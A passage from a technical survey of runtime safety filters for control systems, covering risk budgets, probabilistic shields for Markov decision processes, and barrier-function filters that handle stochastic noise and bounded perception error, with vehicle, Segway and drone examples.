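The budget never rises on average, and it is 1 after a failure. The failure probability is therefore at most the average final budget, which is at most ε. ∎

With ε = 0.05, each approach on the ice uses 0.01 of the risk budget. If the vehicle survives, its budget becomes (q − 0.01)/0.99, so it goes from 0.05 to 0.040, 0.031, 0.021, 0.011 and 0.001. The filter rejects a sixth such approach. It would still accept one that starts a unit farther back, which uses 0.001, but after that the vehicle has to stay where it is or keep a much greater distance. A primary controller that takes many risks can therefore use up the budget early and leave the rest of the mission to the backup, but it can't exceed the total budget.

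*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) proves this kind of guarantee for Markov decision processes. These are models, like that of the vehicle on the ice, with a finite number of states and actions, in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. Computer scientists call an RTA filter for such a model a shield, and mostly use it to protect a learning program while it experiments.

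Their shield attaches the budget to the state as a "safety level", and the learning program works in this enlarged model. The guarantee holds during training as well as afterwards. It requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety and an upper bound on the lowest achievable failure probability. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches this minimum from below, because after k rounds it has counted only the failures that can happen within k steps. Stopping early would underestimate the risk, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use variants that also bound the error.

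### Risks on the branches not taken

Many shields have no budget for the total failure probability. A δ-shield uses only the current state, and blocks an action if the lowest failure probability achievable after taking it exceeds that of the safest action by more than a fixed factor or amount. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this rule gives no guarantee about the total failure probability.

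In one of their examples, the system passes through three stages. The last has an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. At each of the first two, the primary controller can choose between an action without risk and one with a 10% risk. If it takes one risky action, the total failure probability is 0.19, and if it takes both, it is 0.271. With a limit of 0.2, the risky action at the second stage is acceptable only if the controller didn't take the one at the first, and a shield without memory can't distinguish the two cases.

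If the allowed failure probability is zero, a shield can be safe and also never interfere with a primary controller that is already safe. But Heck and colleagues prove that for any allowed failure probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield, even one with memory, can do both.

For the proof, suppose that a coin toss sends the system to one of two junctions. At each junction one action is safe and the other leads to certain failure, and the probability of failure must not exceed 0.5. A controller that chooses the fatal action at only one junction meets this limit, but one that chooses it at both does not. Now suppose that the system arrives at the left junction and the controller chooses the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with a controller that fails only at the left junction, which was within the limit. If the shield allows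 it, the shield must block the fatal action at the right junction in case the controller fails at both, and it then interferes with a controller that fails only at the right. The correct decision depends on what the controller would have done at the other junction, which this run does not reveal.

The budget method has the same difficulty at the coin toss, where the budget of 0.5 has to be divided between the two junctions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave this to the learning program, which outputs a risk budget for each possible outcome along with each action. That works for a program trained inside the shield, but an arbitrary primary controller doesn't output these budgets. The filter then has to divide the budget by its own rule, and it will sometimes block a safe controller.

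Heck and colleagues examine two simple rules. An optimistic shield assumes the controller chose the safest actions on all other branches. It never interferes with a safe controller, but at the junctions it allows both fatal actions, so the system can fail with probability 1. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches. It is safe, but in their tests it permitted no more than a zero-risk shield does.

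Their best shields learn which risks a particular controller tends to take. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through a record of the controller's behaviour and adds each recorded choice, together with the history that led to it, if the worst controller the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit. The shield can also make these additions in operation, but only between runs. If it made them during a run, it would permit the fatal action at whichever junction the coin selected, because it would not have permitted the fatal action at the other junction.

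The following results are for a controller that pursues its task and ignores safety. Each entry gives the failure probability and, in brackets, the share of the controller's choices that the shield permitted.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Zero-risk shield | δ-shield (fixed amount) | Shield learned between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
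| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.047 (84%) |
| Drone delivery, small map | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.160 (54%) |
| Drone delivery, large map | 0.05 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0 (16%) | 0.050 (25%) |

In these four cases the δ-shield either blocks as much as the zero-risk shield or blocks nothing. The version with a fixed factor is no better here, because the lowest achievable risk is zero and so is any multiple of it. The learned shield uses most of the permitted risk, though in the corridor it still blocks four choices out of five. It processed at least 700 queries per second, which is fast enough for most vehicles. However, a shield learned from recorded behaviour needed about 40,000 additions in most tasks to come close to its final permissiveness. The largest model had 87,000 states, far fewer than a fine grid for an aircraft would need.

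All of these shields need the transition probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate them while the learning program explores, and recompute the shield from the estimate. They name two open difficulties: when to recompute, and how much risk to accept early on, when the program has to explore to find out what is dangerous.

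### A condition for each instant

In continuous time a filter can put the success probability into a barrier inequality. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, develop this idea, which they first published in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021). Let F(x) be the probability of staying safe over a chosen period, starting from x. The filter requires

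AF ≥ −α(F − (1 − ε)),

where AF is the average rate at which F changes under the current command, and α is an increasing function that is concave or linear, with α(0) no greater than 0. The inequality has the form of an ordinary barrier condition, with F − (1 − ε) in place of h. For the usual plants it is linear in the command, so a quadratic program can enforce it. The filter considers only the present instant (hence "myopic"), because F already contains the long-term risk.

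F can be the probability of success under the primary controller without intervention, or under the best possible control. Wang, Jing and colleagues estimate the first by simulating many runs and counting the safe ones. They can also reuse runs recorded under a different controller by giving more weight to runs that are more likely under the present controller than under the one that produced them. They estimate the second by approximating the dynamic programming recursion.

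Their theorem states that if F starts above 1 − ε and the command satisfies the inequality at all times, the average of F over all possible runs stays at or above 1 − ε. This holds because α is concave. When the average is 1 − ε, F is above that value in some runs and below it in others. Concavity ensures that the decline permitted in the first group is no larger than the rise required in the second.

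The premise that the inequality holds at all times is hard to satisfy. Outside the safe set, F is zero at the current state and every nearby state, so no command can make it rise. But if α is strictly increasing, the inequality requires F to rise there. A run that has left the safe set therefore violates the premise, and random noise makes some runs leave. If F is the success probability of the best control, the premise can fail even before a run leaves the safe set. No command can raise that probability on average, so the inequality has no solution once F drops below 1 − ε.

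In discrete time, with α(y) = y, the inequality becomes E[F(x_{k+1})] ≥ 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, this is the same test as in the repeated gamble, where the vehicle hit the wall with probability 0.63. A flatter α reduces the risk of each gamble but doesn't limit the number of gambles. The condition is a fast way to keep the current risk low, but a designer who needs to limit risk over a whole mission still has to keep a risk budget.

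### Updating the probability during a run

An engineer can often refine a pre-mission estimate of the success probability once the mission is under way. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (Feng, An and Xu, 2025) does this for a system with a fixed control law. At certain times, an observation reveals that the state lies in some region. The aim is a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe, given everything observed so far.

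By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of failure given the observations is the chance of failure and these observations together, divided by the chance of these observations. If p is an upper bound on the first and q is a lower bound on the second, then

P(safe | observations) ≥ 1 − p/q.

Each bound comes from its own barrier function, which depends on both time and the state. The slow step is an offline search for a non-negative function that is at least 1 in the unsafe region and doesn't increase on average, so that its value bounds the chance of ever entering that region. When an observation arrives, the method starts from this function and works backwards through time, as in dynamic programming, setting the value to zero wherever a state contradicts an observation. Feng and colleagues assume that a failure would be noticed immediately, so the system has not failed before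 the latest observation.

They tested nine systems with up to five observations. The bound rose from 0.436 to 0.873 for an oscillator and fell from 0.704 to 0.124 for a system named "descent". Changes in both directions are expected, because an exact conditional probability, averaged over all possible observations, equals the original probability, so if it rises in some runs it must fall in others.

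The bound can also fall without any increase in danger. If p is too high by 0.01, the error lowers the bound by 0.02 when the observations had a probability of 0.5, but by 0.5 when they had a probability of 0.02. Long or precise sequences of observations are always improbable, so small errors in p matter more as a run continues.

The method is a monitor and doesn't choose commands. Feng and colleagues leave changing the control law in response to the prediction to future work. This isn't trivial, because p and q are both calculated on the assumption that the same control law runs throughout, which isn't true of a filter that switches to a backup. Updates are also too slow for a filter that has to decide every 0.1 seconds. With five observations, an update took between 0.2 and 5.6 seconds on a laptop.

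### Random noise and an opponent

Some disturbances have known statistics and others have only known limits, and one system can be subject to both. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan (2025), in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions*, model this with a stochastic difference inclusion,

x(i+1) ∈ G(x(i), v(i)).

At each step, the noise v is drawn at random from a known distribution. The draw determines a set G(x, v) of possible next states, and an adversary picks one of them, trying to make the system fail.

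Their introductory example is a water tank that starts at level 10 and has to last six months. Rain fills it and is random. Demand empties it and is known only to lie between two limits. Suppose that monthly rain is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and that demand is between 1 and 3. To empty the tank, the adversary always chooses the highest demand. The level then falls by 1 a month on average, and after six months it has a mean of 10 + 12 − 18 = 4 and a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.45. The chance that the tank is empty at month six is

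Φ(−4/2.45) ≈ 0.051.

The chance that the tank runs dry in at least one month is slightly higher, about 0.052, because it can run dry in month five and recover in an unusually wet month six.

Neither a purely worst-case model nor a purely random one works as well here. A worst-case analysis of the rain fails because a normal distribution has no lower limit. If an engineer treated demand as random, independent from month to month and evenly spread between 1 and 3, the chance of an empty tank at month six would be about 0.0002, or 250 times lower. The whole difference comes from an unchecked assumption about demand.

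### What the adversary knows

Suppose the tank also overflows at level 20. An adversary who wants it to overflow chooses the lowest demand, and by symmetry the chance of overflow is again about 0.052. We can also consider an adversary who is satisfied with either outcome.

An adversary that must fix all six demands in advance does best by aiming for one outcome, and the failure probability stays at about 0.052. If it knows the rain for all six months beforehand, it can choose high demand in dry periods and low demand in wet ones, which doubles the failure probability to about 0.10. If it learns the rain month by month, the failure probability is between these two values.

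In Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan's definition, the adversary has full advance knowledge of the noise. For a single step, they take the adversary's best outcome for each value of the noise and then average over the noise. For several steps, they fix the whole sequence of noise values, let the adversary optimise against it, and then average over the sequences. A bound on this probability also holds for every less informed adversary, so it is safe to use, but it can overstate the risk. If emptying is the only danger, it makes no difference whether the adversary sees the noise before choosing, because the highest demand is the worst choice however much it rains.

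For a filter, a natural middle course is an adversary who sees the present noise but not the future. The recursion for V then changes in one place:

V_{k+1}(x) = I(x) · max_u E_v[ min V_k(x′) ],

where the minimum is over all next states x′ that are possible given u and v. The filter commits first, then chance moves, and then the adversary. A risk budget carries over as well, with the average in its third rule taken over the adversary's worst choice for each value of the noise.

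### Replacing the noise by its mean

Such a recursion is even harder to solve than the original one, so Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan look for a barrier function that is easy to check. Their function B is non-negative, at most δ at the start, and greater than Δ in the unsafe region. If B doesn't increase on average, even when the adversary chooses the next state, one would like to conclude that the failure probability is at most δ/Δ.

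The difficulty is the average of a maximum, which is awkward to compute. Two assumptions remove it. B has to be concave, and G has to be convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two possible transitions is also a possible transition. The highest value of B that the adversary can reach is then a concave function of the noise, and by Jensen's inequality its average is no greater than its value at the average noise. It is therefore enough to check

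B(x′) ≤ B(x) for every x′ in G(x, E[v]).

This contains no randomness at all. Under these assumptions, the bound of δ/Δ holds for an unlimited time.

Here the shortcut overestimates B, which measures danger, so the error only adds caution. The same shortcut made the robot in the corridor seem safer than it was, because it overestimated h, a measure of safety.

Requiring concavity is very restrictive, because a non-negative concave function on the whole real line must be constant. The state must therefore be bounded in at least one direction. In the tank model, normally distributed rain can take the level to any value, so the theorem is not useful there.

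The bounds can also be very loose. In one example, the state can move up or down by at most v at each step, with v drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2. The aim is to keep the chance that the state exceeds 20 within four steps below 0.25. Adding up separate bounds for the four steps certifies starting points up to 1, and the concave method raises this to 4.6. But the state can't rise by more than 0.8 in four steps, so it can't exceed 20 in that time from any starting point up to 19.2.

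### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

The same framework covers noise whose distribution is only partly known. If v is normal, with a mean and standard deviation that lie within known ranges, then v equals the mean plus the standard deviation times a standard normal variable. The standard normal variable is random, and the adversary chooses the mean and standard deviation. The adversary may change them at every step, which makes the model more conservative than one with fixed but unknown parameters.

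In the tank example, if the mean monthly rain is known only to lie between 1.5 and 2.5, then in the worst case the mean level after six months is 1 instead of 4, and the chance that the tank is empty at that point is 34% instead of 5%. The family of distributions still has to contain the true one, so allowing for uncertainty about the mean of a normal distribution doesn't protect against rain that isn't normally distributed.

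For Markov decision processes, the equivalent is a set of possible transition probabilities for each action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs shields that keep the failure probability within a limit even under the worst probabilities in these sets. It proves that the shields admit every safe controller and only safe controllers. Heck and colleagues' theorem implies that a shield that uses only the history and the current action could not do both.

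The sets can come from data. With enough samples of each transition, standard methods give ranges that contain the true probabilities with high confidence. A shield built on those ranges is safe with the same confidence. In the paper's experiments, the shields kept the unknown systems safe, and the controllers performed better as more samples narrowed the ranges.

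## How a bounded perception error changes the safe set

Almost all the filters described so far use the true state x, but a real one has only an estimate x̂.

Suppose the sensors place the braking vehicle 0.1 farther from the wall than it is and read its speed 0.1 too low. The road is flat, and the vehicle again starts from rest at d = 1.75 with a primary controller that always commands full acceleration. The ordinary Simplex filter now allows fourteen steps of acceleration instead of thirteen. For the state after the fourteenth step, it computes h = 0.07, which looks safe, but the true value is −0.42. The vehicle is then at d = 0.77 with v = 1.4. It needs a distance of 0.98 to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.65.

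A positive h at the estimate therefore says nothing about the true state unless the error has a bound. An estimate of v = 1 and d = 1.5 gives h = 2, but if the true distance is 0.4, the vehicle is already doomed. If the true state is at most ε away from the estimate, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − Lε,

so the filter can be sure that h(x) is non-negative once h(x̂) is at least Lε.

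### Where the error enters

The example shows the error in the monitor's test, where the filter evaluates F and h at the wrong state.

The constraint can also be in the wrong place. A vehicle with a perfect estimate of its own position can still hit a wall if its map shows the wall 0.1 too far away. Map error and position error add up, unless a sensor measures the gap to the wall directly. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned the positions of two obstacles at the start of each run and then relied on its own odometry. The odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%. At that rate, after the robot has walked 5 metres, its odometry reads 4.1, and every obstacle ahead is 0.9 metres closer than estimated. A fixed error bound would be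 wrong here because the error grows with the distance walked.

The backup controller is the third place, and the easiest to overlook. If the vehicle's backup brakes until the estimated speed is zero and then stops braking, a speed error of 0.1 can leave the vehicle rolling towards the wall at 0.1. Because backing away is always safe in this example, the backup can avoid this problem by braking until the estimate is −0.1, or by applying full braking forever, which requires no estimate. A two-wheeled Segway can't use a backup that works without estimates, because it falls over unless its controller continually reacts to its tilt.

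### Testing every possible state

The basic repair is to admit a command only if it is safe for every state that the system might be in. Let E be the set of all states within the error bound of the current estimate, and let C be a safe set. At every update, the filter

1. forms E from the estimate and the bound,
2. computes the next state under u_des from every state in E,
3. passes u_des on if all of these next states lie in C,
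4. and otherwise applies the backup.

The true state stays in C for all time if it starts there and two premises hold. The true state must be in E at every update, and the backup must keep the true state in C from anywhere in C, whatever estimate it receives. The proof is the Simplex induction again. If x(i) is in C and the filter passed u_des, then x(i) was one of the states it tested, so x(i+1) is in C. If it applied the backup, x(i+1) is in C by the second premise. ∎

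With a bounded disturbance, step 2 also covers every w in W, and the proof doesn't change. The filter can delete from E any state outside C, because the induction has shown that the true state is in C. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) uses this to shrink the set of possible states without another measurement.

For the vehicle, the most dangerous state in E is always the nearest and fastest one. With position error up to e₁, speed error up to e₂ and a disturbance of at most w̄, the filter can be sure that braking will work if

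d̂ ≥ e₁ + (v̂ + e₂)²/(2(1 − w̄)).

| What the filter allows for | Distance needed at v̂ = 1 | Distance needed at v̂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 2 |
| Errors of 0.1 in position and speed | 0.705 | 2.305 |
| The same errors and a disturbance of 0.2 | 0.856 | 2.856 |

The position error adds the same amount to the required stopping distance at any speed, while the amount added by the speed error grows with speed. The disturbance and the perception errors together add more than the sum of their separate effects. At v̂ = 1, the disturbance alone adds 0.125 and the errors alone add 0.205, which sum to 0.330, but together they add 0.356 because weaker brakes take longer to remove the unnoticed extra speed.

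Perception error shrinks the set of estimates that guarantee the vehicle can stop. Unlike a disturbance, it doesn't change the set of true states from which the vehicle can stop, which on a flat road are still those with d ≥ v²/2. How early the filter brakes therefore depends on the direction of the sensor errors. In the run above, the true state is the worst one in E, so the repaired filter brakes at v = 1.3 and d = 0.905, as it would with perfect sensors. If the sensors err by the same amounts in the other direction, it brakes at v = 1.1 and d = 1.145, although the vehicle needs only 0.605 to stop.

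The bound has to hold at every update, not just on average. Suppose the vehicle is at v = 1 and d = 0.5, on the edge of the safe set, and one very wrong reading allows a single step of acceleration. After 0.1 time units, it is at v = 1.1 and d = 0.395. Even if all later readings are perfect, it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.65.

### The measurement-robust barrier condition

An active set invariance filter faces the same problem in a different form, because its inequality must hold at a state it doesn't know. Write p(x) = ∇h·f(x) for the rate at which h changes without any command and q(x) = ∇h·g(x) for the effect of the command on that rate. The ordinary condition is then p(x) + q(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with a condition that uses only the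 estimate:

p(x̂) + q(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) − ε(L_p + L_α + L_q‖u‖) ≥ 0.

- The first three terms are the ordinary condition, evaluated at the estimate.
- ε is the largest possible distance between the estimate and the true state. It may vary with the sensor reading.
- L_p and L_α are Lipschitz constants. They limit how much p(x) and α(h(x)) can change per unit of distance between states.
- L_q‖u‖ covers the uncertainty about what the command will do. It grows with the command, so strong commands need a larger margin.

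The three terms can fall by at most εL_p, εL_q‖u‖ and εL_α between x̂ and x, so if the condition holds at the estimate, the ordinary condition holds at the true state. Because of the ‖u‖ term, the filter has to solve a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic program, but this is still fast.

The condition can be impossible to satisfy even where h is a valid control barrier function. If the actuators have no limits, a command exists when

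ε < max{ ‖q(x̂)‖/L_q, (p(x̂) + α(h(x̂)))/(L_p + L_α) }.

Either the command's effect must exceed the uncertainty about that effect, or the system must be moving safely enough without a command. If neither is true, a stronger command does not help, because the margin it requires grows at least as fast as its benefit.

Limited actuators make this worse. For the vehicle, errors of 0.1 in position and speed give ε = 0.14. If its speed can reach 2, then L_p = 2, L_q = 2 and L_α = 4.47. At v̂ = 1, full braking satisfies the condition only if d̂ is at least 1.10, but it works from every state within the error bounds if d̂ is at least 0.705. Between these distances the filter has no solution, even though full braking is safe.

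Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add a slack variable that lets the filter violate the condition for a large penalty. The program then always has a solution, but it no longer guarantees safety.

A test of the condition used a simulated Segway, whose position and tilt were estimated from a virtual camera by a program trained on 800 labelled images. With the error bound ε set to 0.2, the measurement-robust filter kept the Segway within its limits on tilt and tilt rate, but an ordinary filter didn't. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound, so the theorem didn't strictly cover that run.

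### A Segway in front of a barrier

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) ran the first hardware test in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. They drove a Segway forwards at 1 metre per second, and the filter had to stop it from going beyond 2 metres. A camera with commercial tracking software estimated its position. The team compared these estimates with motion-capture data and chose 0.4 metres as the error bound. The errors in the other measurements were small enough to neglect.

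The safe set was implicit. At each update, the filter started from the estimated state, simulated one second of motion under a backup controller that balances the Segway, and imposed the measurement-robust condition at points along that trajectory. The filter ran 250 times a second on the Segway's own computer. With the ordinary version of the filter, the true position crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds, although the estimated position stayed within it. With the robust version, both positions stayed within the limit.

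The experiment shows that the method is practical, but it is an easy test of the theory. A Segway's dynamics don't depend on its position, so moving the limit from 2 metres to 1.6 could handle a position error of up to 0.4 metres just as well. An error in tilt would be harder to handle, because it would change both the predicted backup trajectory and the commands that keep the Segway upright. The proof also requires true Lipschitz constants, but Cosner and colleagues estimated those of the backup trajectories from the largest gradient they found in simulation, and a steeper one may exist between the samples.

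### Using the exact set of possible states

The measurement-robust condition is so cautious because it assumes the worst for each term separately, though a single true state determines all of them. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, show this with the system

ẋ = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u, h = 1 − x².

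The estimate is x̂ = 1, and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. At the estimate, the command has no effect on h, and the measurement-robust condition has no solution. Yet u = 2 satisfies the ordinary condition at every possible state. This command pushes h down when x is below 1, but the other terms in the condition are large enough to offset that. Those terms become negative near x = 1.05, where the command pushes h up enough to compensate.

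Their filter requires the ordinary condition at every state in E and uses no Lipschitz constants. Each possible state gives a pair of numbers, q(x) and p(x) + α(h(x)). The condition is linear in that pair, so if it holds for some pairs, it also holds for all their weighted averages, as with the corners of a disturbance set. The filter can therefore enclose the pairs in a polygon, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Linear programming duality then turns the requirement for every point of the polygon into a few linear constraints, which a quadratic program can handle. The only loss of precision comes from making the polygon slightly too large.

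The next table shows the three filters applied to the vehicle at v̂ = 1, with errors of up to 0.1 and a primary controller that commands full acceleration.

| Estimated distance | Ordinary filter | Condition at every possible state | Measurement-robust condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | +1 | +0.63 | +0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.73 | no solution |
| 0.705 | −0.80 | −1 | no solution |

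Tan and colleagues simulated a similar system. The ordinary filter failed at every error above zero, and the measurement-robust condition had no solution for errors above 0.1. The filter based on the exact set kept the system safe at every error they tried.

The filter can still lead the system to a state where no safe command exists. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulate a system that has to stay outside an oval region while each of its two coordinates is measured with an error of up to 0.5. The filter applied a safe command whenever one existed, but from several starting points the system reached a state where none did. This happens because the system might be on either side of the region, and a command that would move it away from the region on one side would move it toward the region on the other.

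The proposed remedy is a second barrier that keeps the system where the effect of the command has a known sign, which amounts to choosing a side early. If necessary, a third barrier protects the second, and so on. The resulting safe set is smaller, but a safe command exists everywhere inside it, however large the error is. The construction covers systems with a single command and no actuator limits. The braking vehicle doesn't need it, because braking helps whenever the vehicle is approaching the wall.

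### Margins that don't depend on the error bound

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* takes a different approach, in which the designer can build the filter without knowing the bound. The filter requires

p(x̂) + q(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁‖q(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖q(x̂)‖²,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants. The idea is to treat an error in the estimate as an error in the command. A filter that reads x̂ issues the command that suits x̂. If its output changes by at most L per unit of distance, that command differs from the right one by at most Lε.

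If Lε is no more than γ₁, the original safe set stays invariant. If Lε is greater and α(h) = h, then h can fall to, but not below, −(Lε − γ₁)²/(4γ₂). For example, with L = 2 and γ₁ = γ₂ = 1, the original set stays invariant for errors up to 0.5, while an error of 1 lets h fall to −0.25. The designer still needs a bound on the error to know which of these sets the guarantee covers.

Larger constants don't always help, because they also make the filter more sensitive to its input, which increases L. They can also be very restrictive. In one simulation, with both constants at 2 and an error of only 0.1, a robot that had to stay in a corridor hardly left the middle. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, therefore adjust the constants during operation. Their filter samples states around the current estimate, measures how much its own command varies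 among them, and picks the constants that minimize the predicted expansion of the safe set. They used this filter on a tracked robot that navigated by camera and inertial sensors. Sampling can miss the worst state, so the prediction is an approximation.

### A learned margin

Rober and colleagues compared most of these filters and added two of their own. The first takes the worst case of p(x) + α(h(x)) over all possible states but evaluates q only at the estimate. It doesn't need to find a single command that works on both sides of an obstacle, so the system doesn't hesitate in front of obstacles. However, the command's effect may be worse at the true state than at the estimate. After choosing a command, the filter can calculate how large this difference could be and certify the command as safe if its margin is at least that large.

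Their second filter, which has no formal guarantee, replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network that outputs the margin. They trained the network to imitate the worst-case filter, then adjusted it on simulated runs to reduce the margin wherever it wasn't needed.

The test was a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables that had to fly past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. Each filter flew 1,000 times, with a constant random error in each flight. These are the results at an error level of 0.3:

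| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs that timed out | Time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 17.7% | 0 | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed margin, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0 | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed margin, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8% | 0 | 0.59 ms |
| Margin adjusted during operation | 15.7% | 0 | 0.54 ms |
| Exact set of possible states | 0 | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case p and α(h) | 0 | 0 | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0 | 0 | 0.57 ms |

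The exact-set filter was safe but slow to compute, and in some runs it never got past the obstacle. The learned filter did as well as the worst-case filter used to train it, in a quarter of the time. It had no failures in 1,000 runs, which puts its failure rate below about 0.3% for random errors of this kind. This is weaker evidence about errors that an attacker chooses, or errors larger than those in training.

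The team then ran the learned filter on the four-legged robot with the drifting odometry, after adding a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten runs with the learned filter and in seven of ten with the ordinary one. If the two filters were equally safe, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five, so the simulations are the stronger evidence.

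### Drones with poor satellite navigation

When the primary controller is learned, the filter can give the controller the worst possible state as input instead of using that state to check the controller's commands. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two methods in simulated city airspace with about 65 delivery drones. Each drone follows a fixed route, and a neural network trained with perfect position data commands it once a second to accelerate, slow down or hold its speed. Two drones within 100 metres of each other count as a near-collision.

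The simulated adversary distorts each position coordinate by up to 60 metres and each speed by up to 2 metres per second, in the direction that best hides the danger. The filter has no access to the actual error, so it assumes the error lies within a fixed radius. For every pair of drones, it calculates the state within that radius that has the lowest value of h, which combines distance and closing speed.

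Using this state to override commands made almost no difference, but feeding it to the network reduced near-collisions from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over all error levels. The filter in the next table assumed a radius of 42 metres.

| Largest actual position error | Near-collisions per episode, unfiltered | With corrected input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
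| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei explain that the network has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and that a filter which looks one second ahead disrupts this. They add that overriding commands at least offers a provable guarantee, but the override filter they tested doesn't have one. It checks a command only at the state with the lowest h, whereas the proof requires a check at every possible state. The filter also assumes that the other drone holds its speed. Its poor result is therefore not evidence against a properly implemented worst-case filter. Correcting the network's input has no guarantee either, because the outcome depends on how the network responds.

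### When the error exceeds the bound

If the true error is larger than the designed radius, the true state may not be among those the filter tested, so the proof no longer applies. Suppose the vehicle's filter allows for errors of 0.1, but the sensors read the speed 0.2 too low and the distance to the wall 0.2 too high. At v̂ = 1 and d̂ = 0.705, the filter still classifies the vehicle as able to stop. The true values are v = 1.2 and d = 0.505, and the vehicle hits the wall at a speed of about 0.66 even if it brakes immediately.

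The measurement-robust condition provides no weaker guarantee when its main one fails. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* compares it with the fixed-margin filter on the scalar system from the duality example, starting from x = 1.3, slightly outside the safe set. Beyond a certain error, the state grew without limit under the measurement-robust filter but stayed bounded under the fixed-margin filter. This is a good reason to prefer the fixed margin for a system that can tolerate a small violation.

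For the drones, the filter's protection depended on how far the actual error exceeded the radius. With a radius of 42 metres, the corrected input still prevented most near-collisions when the error reached 60 metres, but with a radius of 6 metres it did little once the error reached 15. A radius of 60 metres caused more near-collisions than having no filter when navigation was working normally, because the network kept reacting to dangers that weren't there.

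## Safety defined on an estimate or a belief

A filter that builds its set of possible states from the latest reading alone discards the information from earlier readings. Suppose the vehicle stands still in front of the wall and its distance sensor is wrong by up to 0.1. A reading of 1.05 means the wall is between 0.95 and 1.15 away. If the next reading is 0.91, the distance must also lie between 0.81 and 1.01. Together, the two readings narrow the distance to between 0.95 and 1.01, a range less than a third as wide as either reading gives alone.

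A series of readings can also determine quantities that no single reading measures. Suppose the vehicle has no speed sensor. If it moves and the filter receives the vehicle's commands, two distance readings taken a time T apart determine its speed to within 0.2/T, so after 2 time units the speed error is at most 0.1.

### Keeping a set, or keeping a mean and a covariance

Set-membership estimation keeps every state that is consistent with the data. At each update, the estimator

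1. replaces its current set with all the states reachable from it under the last command and any allowed disturbance,
2. and deletes the states that the new reading rules out.

As long as the bounds on the disturbance and the sensor error hold, the true state is in the set. A Simplex filter that tests every possible state can use this set directly, with no change to its proof. The guarantee has no time limit and involves no probabilities. The exact set becomes more complicated and takes more computation with every reading, so practical estimators enclose it in a simpler shape and lose some precision.

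If a bound is wrong, the set of possible states may become empty, which at least exposes the mistake. The set may also shrink to a wrong value. For example, if the true distance is 1 and the sensor error is assumed to be at most 0.1, readings of 0.95 and 1.15 leave 1.05 as the only possible distance.

A Kalman filter keeps only a mean x̂ and a covariance Σ, which describes the size and direction of the likely errors. It assumes random noise of known strength. In continuous time, it corrects x̂ by K(y − ŷ), where y is the reading, ŷ is the reading it expected and K = ΣCᵀR⁻¹. The difference y − ŷ is called the innovation. The covariance follows

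Σ̇ = AΣ + ΣAᵀ + Q − ΣCᵀR⁻¹CΣ.

Here A and C are linear approximations of the dynamics and the sensor, and Q and R are the assumed strengths of the disturbance and the sensor noise. For a single directly measured coordinate whose dynamics add no uncertainty, the equation becomes Σ̇ = q − Σ²/r. Disturbances add uncertainty at the rate q and sensor readings remove it at the rate Σ²/r, so Σ settles at √(qr).

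The readings don't appear in the equation for Σ, so the covariance describes how large the errors should be if Q and R are right, whatever the errors actually are. Suppose the standing vehicle's sensor always reads 0.1 too far. After 100 readings, a Kalman filter that assumes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 reports a standard deviation of 0.01, but its estimate is off by 0.1, ten times as much. The repeated readings don't narrow a set-membership estimator's range, but that range, from 1 to 1.2, still includes the true distance of 1.

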